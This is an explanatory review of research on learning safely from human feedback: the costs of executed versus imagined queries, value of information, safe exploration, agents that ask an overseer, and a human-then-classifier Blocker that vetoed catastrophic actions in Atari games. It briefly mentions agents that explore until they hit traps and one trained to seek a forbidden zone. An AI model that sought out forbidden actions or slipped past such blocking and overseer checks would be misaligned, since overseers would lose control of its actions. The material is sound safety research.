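# The hidden costs of asking humans to judge possibly unsafe behaviour

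## What does it cost to ask a person about dangerous behaviour?

Developers often teach an AI system what people find acceptable by asking people to judge examples. People mark things the system did, or might do, as good or bad, and the system learns from many of these judgments. Somebody or something has to produce the examples first, and producing an example of dangerous behaviour can cause the harm that the developers wanted to prevent. People also have to look at the examples, even when the behaviour is unpleasant.

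The usual example is a car near a cliff. If the car learns only from its own experience, it has to go over the edge before anyone can label the fall as bad. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, built a harmless version in a simulated arena with no walls, where an agent (the program that makes the decisions) collects apples and can fall off the side. They gave a standard learning algorithm one point for each apple and took one away for each fall. It learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. Penalties of 5 and 10 points made the results worse, because the algorithm never found a working strategy. The falls were harmless in simulation, but the same algorithm could find the edge of a real cliff only by going over it.

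### Learning from rewards and from people

The apple collector learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them, such as one run across the arena from the starting point to the fall. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will avoid a disastrous action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

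In a game, the reward comes from the score. Nobody can write a scoring program for "drive considerately" or "give a decent answer", so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts from human judgements how good or bad a behaviour is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) explains the usual method for chatbots. A person picks the better of two responses, the reward model learns to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning then steers the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Judgements about moving bodies can be simpler. In an experiment in *TraCeS* (2025), a person watched a simulated robot run and marked each attempt as a violation if the robot fell over within 150 timesteps. Each training run used 100 of these labels.

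Labels take time and money, and most of them add little to what the reward model can already predict. The standard remedy is active learning, in which the learner selects the examples that a person will judge. Each example it submits is called a query. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used this approach to match or beat conventional datasets for training chatbots with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

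### Three ways to produce a query, and what each one costs

The most direct way to ask a person about dangerous behaviour is an executed query, in which the agent carries out the behaviour in the real environment and a person judges it. Unlike other methods, this can cause harm in the world, and any harm happens before the person gives a label. It also takes labour, because somebody has to be available whenever the agent acts. Anyone who watches a real accident also faces some exposure, meaning contact with disturbing material. But the label is about as reliable as labels get, because the person judges what really happened.

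Asking people questions can itself do harm. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a health app that nudges people to be more active. The app has to survey its users to time its nudges well, but frequent surveys burden them and may make them stop using the app. The researchers therefore model the harm of a survey as a later drop in engagement rather than an immediate penalty.

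A second option is to have a generative model write or draw the example. A chatbot drafts a threatening message, an annotator (a person paid to label or rate examples) reads it, and no member of the public receives it. This can nearly eliminate harm in the outside world, but the annotator is still exposed to a real threatening text. The amount of labour depends on how rare the material is. OpenAI researchers found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017% (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). At those rates, an annotator who reads prompts at random gets through about 2,500 for each case of self-harm and nearly 6,000 for each hateful threat. Labelling errors are a bigger worry here than with a fall off a cliff, because people disagree about what counts as hateful. The OpenAI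 team held regular calibration sessions to settle borderline cases but still found mislabelled examples.

The learner can also imagine the behaviour. It uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an agent's actions, and shows a person the predicted trajectory as a video. This query is hypothetical because nobody carries the behaviour out. A drafted message that describes an action nobody takes is also hypothetical. Most of the labour goes into building the simulator. In the apple arena, contractors spent 160 hours exploring to produce training data for the world model, and then only 10 hours judging imagined clips. Exposure was mild, mostly monotony and, in one round, some motion sickness from a slow interface. The main weakness is error, since the world model may show the wrong consequences, or show the right ones in a form the viewer doesn't recognise as dangerous.

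Readers of published results can easily underestimate label error, one of the four costs, because researchers often replace the person with a program that knows the right answer. The experiments in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), for example, used feedback computed from the true cost function, though the paper acknowledges that real feedback is often noisy, especially from people.

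### What an answer is worth

Whether a query is worth making depends on what the answer will change. Decision analysts call this the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before having to choose. Robert Schlaifer measured it in 1959 as an expected sum of money. Later writers used the gain in expected utility, or the highest price a decision maker should pay for the answer. These measures agree for someone who is neutral about risk.

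For a query about behaviour, the value of information is the expected gain from a better later decision, and the costs come off that:

$$\text{net value} = \big(\text{expected value of deciding with the label} - \text{value of deciding now}\big) - (\text{labour} + \text{harm} + \text{exposure})$$

Label error has no term of its own. A wrong label leads to a worse decision, so error shrinks the first bracket.

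In an invented example, a robot can choose whether to cross a wet ramp that is unsafe with probability 0.1. Crossing a safe ramp is worth 100, staying off is worth 0, and asking a person carries a fee of 1. An accident means a loss of 2,000 and can happen only once because it wrecks the robot. This makes it a catastrophe, an error that later good behaviour cannot repair.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
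|---|---|---|
| Stays off the ramp | – | 0 |
| Crosses without asking | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 | −110 |
| Crosses, and a person labels the crossing (executed query) | −110 − 1 | −111 |
| Asks about an imagined crossing; the person never errs | 0.9 × 100 − 1 | 89 |
| Asks about an imagined crossing; people miss the danger 5% of the time | 90 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 2,000 − 1 | 79 |
| Asks about an imagined crossing; people miss the danger 44.5% of the time | 90 − 0.1 × 0.445 × 2,000 − 1 | 0 |

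The executed query is the worst choice in the table, even below crossing blindly. The risk of an accident is the same, and there is an added fee for a label that comes too late to prevent it. The hypothetical query is the best choice because the answer arrives while the robot can still stay off the ramp.

People could also miss the danger more than 40% of the time before asking them stopped being worthwhile, but this threshold depends on the assumed numbers. If the accident cost were 20,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even miss rate would drop to 4.45%, which a tired annotator could easily exceed. The table also assumes that people never judge a safe ramp to be dangerous. A 5% rate of such false alarms would lose 4.5, compared with 10 for a 5% rate of misses.

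The table also omits the harm of exposure to the imagined crash. If that harm to the person judging it exceeds 89, the query is a loss overall. The robot's owner would still gain, because the owner gets the benefit while someone else watches the crash. A developer who counts only the fee will therefore keep asking even when the harm outweighs the benefit.

### Paying to see the reward

The label on the wet ramp was useless because the robot had no later decision to improve. Usually the same choice recurs, and an agent can accept a loss now to do better in later rounds. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) formalised this in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their agent chooses an action and whether to see its reward. Seeing the reward incurs a fixed fee *c*, which represents the human effort of evaluation. The agent tries to maximise total reward minus total fees.

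They began with the simplest setting, a "multi-armed bandit", in which the agent picks repeatedly from a fixed menu of actions with unknown average rewards. They measure failure as regret, the shortfall against an agent that knew the best action from the start and never had to ask:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 if it does not. $R_t$ counts in every round, so if an action hurts someone, $R_t$ includes the harm even when the agent does not pay to look.

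In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but with a fee it grows with the two-thirds power. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 100 versus about 464. The difference comes from actions that are nearly equally good. An ordinary agent can take its time telling them apart because it loses very little when it picks the slightly worse one, whereas an agent that pays for each observation loses the full fee every time it checks.

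Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, but it is hard to know when to stop. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops too early, because a single further observation rarely changes which action seems best and so appears worthless. Their rule of thumb is to estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, multiply that number by the fee for each observation, and compare the result with the expected loss from committing to an action now.

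For tasks with many connected situations they estimate the value of information by comparing two agents, one that knows the reward of a particular action in a particular situation and one that does not. The number of times to query that action is then

$$N = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}$$

where $E$ is the number of remaining episodes (complete attempts at the task) and $k$ sets how eager the agent is to ask. With $k = 1$, 1,000 episodes to go, a fee of 10 and a value of 0.2 per episode, the agent asks 20 times. One consequence is that the agent should never ask about situations it cannot avoid. The opening position in chess occurs in every game, and knowing how good it is changes no move. In a test environment shaped like a long Y, where only the two end points were worth asking about, methods based on this estimate did better than the alternatives. In a plain chain of situations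 they asked too much and did worse, and when the fee was high, never asking at all did remarkably well. The authors call the work preliminary, and the environments were tiny.

The assumption that matters most for dangerous behaviour is that the agent can ask only about the action it is taking at that moment. Every query in this framework is therefore an executed query, so the agent must take a dangerous action to ask about it. The paper notes that an agent with a good enough picture of its situation could ask about past or hypothetical actions, but leaves that case to later work.

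Some follow-up work kept the fee for asking. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) also studied how an agent should decide when a human reward label is worth the fee. Gao and colleagues, in their work on a health app, point out that a learner that only needs to know rewards can gradually stop asking as its estimates improve, while one that needs to track a person's changing mood or motivation may have to keep asking indefinitely.

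Another branch of research deals with answers that are unavailable at any price, because the supervisor has gone home or the sensors do not cover the area. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent tries for a while to observe such a reward and then assumes the worst. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold, one to a snake, and a third to an outcome the agent can never observe, which might be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent gives up on the third path and takes the gold, so it may miss the treasure. The robot at the ramp also loses out through caution if it has nobody to ask, because it stays off and forgoes the 90 that a correct answer would have been worth on average.

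### Why the useful questions are the unpleasant ones

The value of information is zero when the learner already knows the answer, and small when the answer matters little. Both facts lead the learner to ask more about dangerous situations. Suppose the chance that the ramp is unsafe is only 1%. If an accident would mean a loss of 2,000, the robot would cross anyway, and a perfect answer is worth 20, the expected loss it prevents. If an accident would mean a loss of 20,000, the same answer is worth 99. The robot is no less certain about the ramp, but the answer is worth nearly five times as much because the possible accident is worse.

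Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that real learners cannot calculate the value of information exactly, because they would have to average over all possible trajectories, each under the best strategy for a reward model that does not exist yet. Designers therefore use substitutes, most commonly the reward model's uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, continually update an estimate of this uncertainty and use it to choose the next comparison. Reddy and colleagues also search for behaviour with uncertain rewards, as well as novel behaviour and behaviour with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Searching for the highest predicted rewards exposes behaviour that the model wrongly scores well, while searching for the lowest finds what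 the model predicts are the worst things the agent could do. The researchers do not regard this last search as an approximation to the value of information, but they include it because ordinary training data contain few flagrantly unsafe examples and adding more helped in practice.

In robotics, the method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks start and end points for a demonstration that are as close as possible to a point believed unsafe, subject to a minimum probability of being safe. A demonstration far from an obstacle would reveal little about where the obstacle begins. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a similar method for industrial control, in which the controller looks for data about which its model is still uncertain, but only within a conservative set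 of actions. Both methods need an explicit safety constraint because the search for information would otherwise lead the system into unsafe states.

The need to save human labour is also a reason to make dangerous behaviour more frequent. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play video games and block its fatal moves, and found that the watcher spent most of the time on harmless frames. They suggest, among other remedies, an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, so that the person collects enough examples in fewer hours but sees more attempted catastrophes in each hour.

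With text, active learning gives people more harmful material to label than random selection does. Markov and colleagues compared the two methods in batches of about 2,000 samples from OpenAI's user traffic. About 3.4% of the random samples contained something undesired, against about 40% of the actively selected ones, or roughly 800 items per batch instead of 68. Hateful content with threats or calls for violence was 22 times as common as in the random sample, and sexual content involving minors was 10 times as common. Part of this increase was deliberate, because the procedure included a step that picked samples the existing classifier scored as likely violations. But selecting by uncertainty alone has a similar effect. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, ran simulations that selected the comments whose classification was most uncertain, and the selections shifted from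 mostly harmless towards an even split between abusive and harmless.

Researchers rarely report whether active learning exposes annotators to more abuse or less, because they usually count labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the problem as getting the most information out of a limited annotation budget. Figures from Kirk and colleagues allow a rough answer. In one test, they used a pool of 20,000 Wikipedia comments, 5% of which were personal attacks. With active learning, their language model needed 220 labels to reach 90% of the score it achieved with all 20,000. Labelling everything would have shown annotators 1,000 attacks, so active learning clearly reduces exposure by that standard. Random selection is a tougher comparison, because it needed only 320 to 370 labels to reach the same score, and at 5% those would include fewer than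 20 attacks. If one in ten of the 220 comments chosen by active learning were abusive, annotators would see 22 attacks. They could therefore read about a third fewer comments than under random selection and still see more abuse. Kirk and colleagues add that the comments a model is uncertain about may also take people longer to label or do them more harm, which a count of labels doesn't measure either.

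## Can an agent learn what is unsafe without trying it?

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't reverse its choice. No learner can guarantee a good result in this problem without help or prior knowledge.

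Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step and Hell gives 0, for *T* steps. The agent has no evidence before its first move, so its probability *p* of going left is the same whichever side Heaven is on. Its expected total is *pT* if Heaven is on the left and (1 − *p*)*T* if Heaven is on the right. These add up to *T*, so at least one is no more than *T*/2. Over a million steps, the agent therefore falls at least 500,000 short of the best possible total, on average, in one of the two worlds. More time doesn't help, because the agent learns where Heaven is only by making a move it can't reverse.

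In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes the same argument with two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads into a trap, a state that permanently destroys value. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that such states don't exist. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of resettable problems eventually enter every trap they encounter. The apple collector in the simulated arena could fall more than 900 times because each fall only ended one attempt. Training in a simulator or a learned world model makes such mistakes harmless, provided the simulator or model contains the same dangers as the real environment.

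### The agent that tries everything

A more lenient standard grades the agent only on how well it does from its current state. An agent in Hell meets this standard, since every action there is equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this standard is dangerous to aim for.

They study agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that

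$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the reward the agent can expect from now on in environment $\nu$, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The gap has to close in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A weaker version of the standard requires only that the gap shrink to zero on average over time.

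The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, under which the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't receive nearly the maximum for nearly all of the future it cares about.

Suppose a robot passes a high-voltage cabinet every day and at some point stops touching it for good. Nothing it has seen rules out a rival world that is identical to the real one except that the next touch would bring maximum reward forever. In that world, touching the cabinet has a value of 1 every day, while the robot's actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal unless it touches the cabinet again, and the same argument then applies to the touch after that. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" Lemma, and it covers any computable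 behaviour, of any fixed length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If each touch has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it survives 100 touches with a probability of at most about 37% and 1,000 touches with a probability of at most about 0.004%. With infinitely many touches, destruction is certain, so the robot can avoid it only if the opportunity disappears. The full theorem is that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues count inaccessibility as incapacitation, because an advanced real-world agent with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its ability to act. For the weaker version of asymptotic optimality, they prove a slightly weaker result, in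 which the event either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency.

The theorem gives no timescale, so destruction could be a long way off. It also applies only to agents with this particular aim. An agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which it should. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the date will never come, and another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to take the 0.5, even though it will never learn whether the date comes. Such an agent's safety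 depends on its initial beliefs, since it will still run a risk that it wrongly thinks is small.

### Growing outward from a known safe point

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent knows nothing about either action. Safe exploration, which means learning about an unknown environment without causing unacceptable harm, is easier if the agent starts with one action it knows is safe and if similar actions have similar results. It can then try actions similar to the safe one and gradually find more that are safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm based on these two assumptions. One application was choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted in people with spinal cord injuries, where clinicians must find the most helpful pattern without applying a painful one.

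SafeOpt has to keep the quality $f(x)$ of every setting it tries above a threshold $h$. It assumes that quality changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between settings. With perfect measurements, trying a safe setting $x'$ shows that another setting $x$ is also safe whenever

$$f(x') - L\,d(x',x) \ge h$$

If the threshold is 0, $L$ is 1 and a setting scores 3, every setting within 3 units of it is safe. Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt replaces $f(x')$ with the lower end of a confidence interval. In each round, it tries the setting with the widest confidence interval among those that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and gets within a chosen error of the best setting it can reach.

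An agent that tries only what it knows is safe can't reach every safe setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines a region as safely reachable if the agent, starting from its known safe point and reducing its uncertainty within the safe set, would eventually classify that region as safe. The agent can't reach settings beyond an unsafe gap. Suppose the gap begins 2 units ahead of the agent's current setting, and quality changes by at most 1 per unit. The current setting then scores at most 2 above the threshold, so the agent can certify at most 2 units ahead, up to the edge of the gap. As the agent moves closer, the highest possible score drops along with the distance, so it never certifies anything on the far side, even if the best therapy is there.

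More measurements wouldn't change this, and Sui and colleagues note that no safe algorithm limited to the same information could do better. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents a method that avoids the problem by requiring more knowledge at the start. For linear safety constraints, the number of known safe actions it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. SafeOpt also depends on a correct value of $L$. If quality can drop faster than the agent assumes, SafeOpt will certify unsafe settings. It also treats each trial as separate, so it doesn't cover agents whose choices affect the situations they face later.

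### Asking an overseer

An overseer is a person who can advise an agent or block its actions while it learns. Theoretical papers often call this person a "mentor" or "adviser". The agent can ask the overseer about an action before taking it, as the robot did when it asked about an imagined crossing of the wet ramp.

In Kosoy's version, the agent can let the overseer make any move in its place. The overseer must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of picking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the overseer behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the overseer would never take that action in the current situation.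 If one does, the agent lets the overseer move instead. As long as the true hypothesis is still among the plausible ones, the agent therefore takes only actions that the overseer might take, and those are safe. There is a small probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis, and it could then take an unsafe action.

Kosoy proved that the agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the overseer is mediocre. The bound on regret grows with the three-quarters power of the time horizon, and the bound on handovers with the one-quarter power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives bounds of about 31,600 for regret and only 32 for handovers. But both bounds also grow with roughly the 1.5 power of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, they are about a thousand times larger, and the regret bound exceeds the total reward available.

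Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to an overseer. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that, in any computable environment, the probability of a handover falls to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the overseer. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The overseer knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the overseer and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over about 6.7% of its moves. They say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on what it has learned.

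Neither of these agents suits a world in which the same situation rarely occurs twice. Kosoy's agent needs a finite set of situations and hypotheses, and Mentee needs calculations over all computable environments, which no real machine could complete. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the hypotheses with a measure of how similar two situations are. They first showed that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the overseer never would.

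Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action carries only a tiny risk, but the agent keeps taking them. For example, suppose the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. If a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through the whole run is roughly 1 in 77,000.

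The result is positive if the overseer's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. In that case, the 2024 paper gives an algorithm whose total added risk of catastrophe and rate of asking both fall to zero as the time horizon grows. But an agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it never does anything useful. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward this way, then showed in their 2025 paper that it can.

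### From safety to reward in three steps

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the overseer rather than against a perfect agent:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first sum is the reward the overseer would collect by following policy $\pi^m$ through the situations $s^m_t$ it leads to. The second is the reward the agent collects from its actions $a_t$ in the situations $s_t$ it reaches itself. Both start from the same situation. If the overseer goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step, a loss that asymptotic optimality would have ignored. But the measure is only as good as the overseer, because an agent that copies a reckless overseer has no regret.

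The assumption about similarity is called local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$. If the agent is in situation $s$ but does what the overseer would do in $s'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable description of the two cases would have to place them far apart. The agent only needs to measure how far it is from the nearest relevant situation in which it has already asked, and doesn't need to know that description or the value of $L$.

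The proof takes a standard learning algorithm and adapts it in three steps, called reductions.

1. The standard algorithm expects to hear the right answer at every step. Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask at random, *k* times on average over *T* steps, and run the algorithm only on those steps. This multiplies the number of wrong actions by about *T*/*k*.
2. The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks the overseer in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if the agent has already asked within a distance ε of it and the overseer took the action that the agent is now considering. Any remaining wrong action then adds a risk of at most *L*ε.
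3. The last reduction changes nothing in the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues show that if the total added risk over the whole run is small, the agent visits nearly the same situations as the overseer and so earns nearly the same reward. Regret is at most about *T* times the total added risk.

The resulting regret grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The figures below are calculated from the proof for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

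| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions (*k*) | 31,600 | 534,000 |
| Distance that counts as familiar (ε) | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Wrong actions (*T*/*k*) | 32 | 1.9 |
| Total added risk | 0.032 | 0.53 |
| Regret | 31,600 | 534,000 |

With one dimension, the agent loses about 3% of the maximum reward. With ten, it loses more than half, despite asking at more than half of all steps. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per step eventually goes to zero. Getting it down to 10% takes about 10,000 steps with one dimension and 10²² steps with ten, which would take over 300 trillion years at one step per second.

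The bound on questions has the same exponent, but it is also multiplied by the diameter of the set of situations the agent visits, raised to the power *n*. If that diameter is 2 instead of 1, the factor in ten dimensions is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The bound then allows hundreds of millions of questions in a run of a million steps, so it doesn't limit how many the agent can ask. A real medical case or traffic scene would probably take far more than ten numbers to describe.

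Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than linear when *n* is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect way to measure distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. Their result is best read as a proof that an agent can, in principle, both learn safely and become self-sufficient. The result also covers only the number of questions, not the hours someone has to be available to answer them.

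### Doing nothing when unsure

Sometimes there are no overseers, or too few for the number of systems in use. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask how well an agent can do if it can always decline to act. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it either commits to following that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. As with SafeOpt, similar situations give similar rewards.

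Two negative results show the limits of what caution can achieve. In the first, very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar is infinite. There are then rewards for which any agent that always commits to an action in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation is, has infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, because they begin by trying every action once.

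The other result concerns situations that are all far from anything familiar. Suppose each is at distance *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, and committing is either always worth 1 or always worth 1 − *LT*, with equal probability. An agent that never commits forgoes a total of *T* if committing was good. An agent that commits even once loses *LT* − 1 if it was bad. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to *T* for both agents. This is close to the original Heaven or Hell problem, and being able to abstain doesn't solve it.

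Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that does learn. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situations, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of *T*, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and keeps committing in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, average regret per round goes to zero.

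In one dimension, ignoring constants, the bound becomes better than always abstaining only somewhere past 20 million rounds. At one million rounds, the part of the bound that covers the trusted region is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million.

The agent also still learns about harm by causing some. Inside the trusted region it makes mistakes that Liaw and Plaut regard as bad but not catastrophic, because the agent can make up for them over a long enough run. They note that their model contains no traps or other errors that remain irreparable however long the agent runs. The model also requires that doing nothing is always safe, which is false for a car at speed or a surgeon halfway through an operation.

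### Keeping every policy safe during human feedback

A chatbot that abstained throughout training would give people nothing to judge, so developers want it to respond while it learns, but without going through a harmful phase on the way to a good final policy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With high probability, it keeps every policy run during training within set limits on harm, including the slightly altered copies it runs to work out how to adjust the policy.

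Like SafeOpt, the method starts from a known safe point, in this case a policy that already meets every safety requirement with some margin to spare. It then maximises

$$\text{helpfulness} + \eta \sum_i \log(\text{margin}_i)$$

where each margin is the amount by which the policy exceeds one safety requirement and η sets the strength of the safety term. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy back from the boundary. People supply all the information. They give yes-or-no judgements on whether a response is safe, from which the method estimates the margins, and they compare responses from the current policy with responses from an altered copy to show which changes help. The method then uses a cautious estimate of each margin and limits every update so that no margin shrinks by more than half.

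The proof also requires that people's answers depend on the true quality of a response through a known formula, that small changes to the policy have limited effects, and that near the boundary there is always some change that improves all the endangered margins at once.

The requirements apply to a policy's average behaviour, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still occasionally produce a seriously harmful response, as long as its other responses are safe enough to offset it. Limiting only the average may be acceptable for mildly offensive text, but a policy that is safe on average can still cause a catastrophe.

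Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with six situations, three actions and three safety requirements. They compared it with an earlier method that enforces safety only on average over the course of training. Between 67% and 69% of the earlier method's policies broke at least one requirement, depending on how noisy the feedback was. None of the new method's policies did, but they earned rewards further from the best achievable.

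They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, but adjusted only eight numbers in a small add-on to keep the computation manageable. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy crossed the safety limit. The earlier method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were over the limit. Neither experiment involved human evaluators. In the language-model test, the researchers simulated 256 evaluators using scores from two existing reward models.

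Real evaluators would have had a great deal to do. If ε is the permitted error in the final policy and *d* is the number of adjustable parameters, the number of human judgements grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\,\varepsilon^{-7}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving the permitted error multiplies the first term by 2⁸, or 256. Chen and colleagues stress that this leading term doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it dominates only when the permitted error is smaller than 1/*d*⁵. With just eight parameters that is about 0.00003. At larger errors the second term dominates, and it grows 128-fold when the error is halved and 32-fold when the number of parameters doubles.

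In each of the language-model experiment's 300 rounds, 256 simulated evaluators each judged the safety of 1,024 responses. That is about 79 million judgements, not counting comparisons. At ten seconds each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 109 years to make them.

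## What does it take for a person to block every unsafe action?

An agent that decides when to ask an overseer can decide wrongly. Having the overseer check every action before it takes effect is more cautious. Saunders and colleagues called this human-intervention reinforcement learning, and in 2017 they tested whether it would let an agent learn without a single catastrophe.

A person reviews each action the agent proposes, along with the current situation, before the agent can take it. The person lets most actions through. If an action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. These decisions train a classifier called the Blocker to predict what the person would block. Once the Blocker does well on examples kept out of its training, it permanently replaces the person.

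### Three Atari games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one event in each game to treat as one. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person can prevent all of these at the last moment without being skilled at the game. Many real accidents are harder to stop because the decisive mistake comes long before the harm.

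Two of the researchers slowed each game down and checked every frame for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers started the Blocker on a very strict setting, which also blocked many harmless actions, and relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while the agents with oversight in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to different agents, including one they trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

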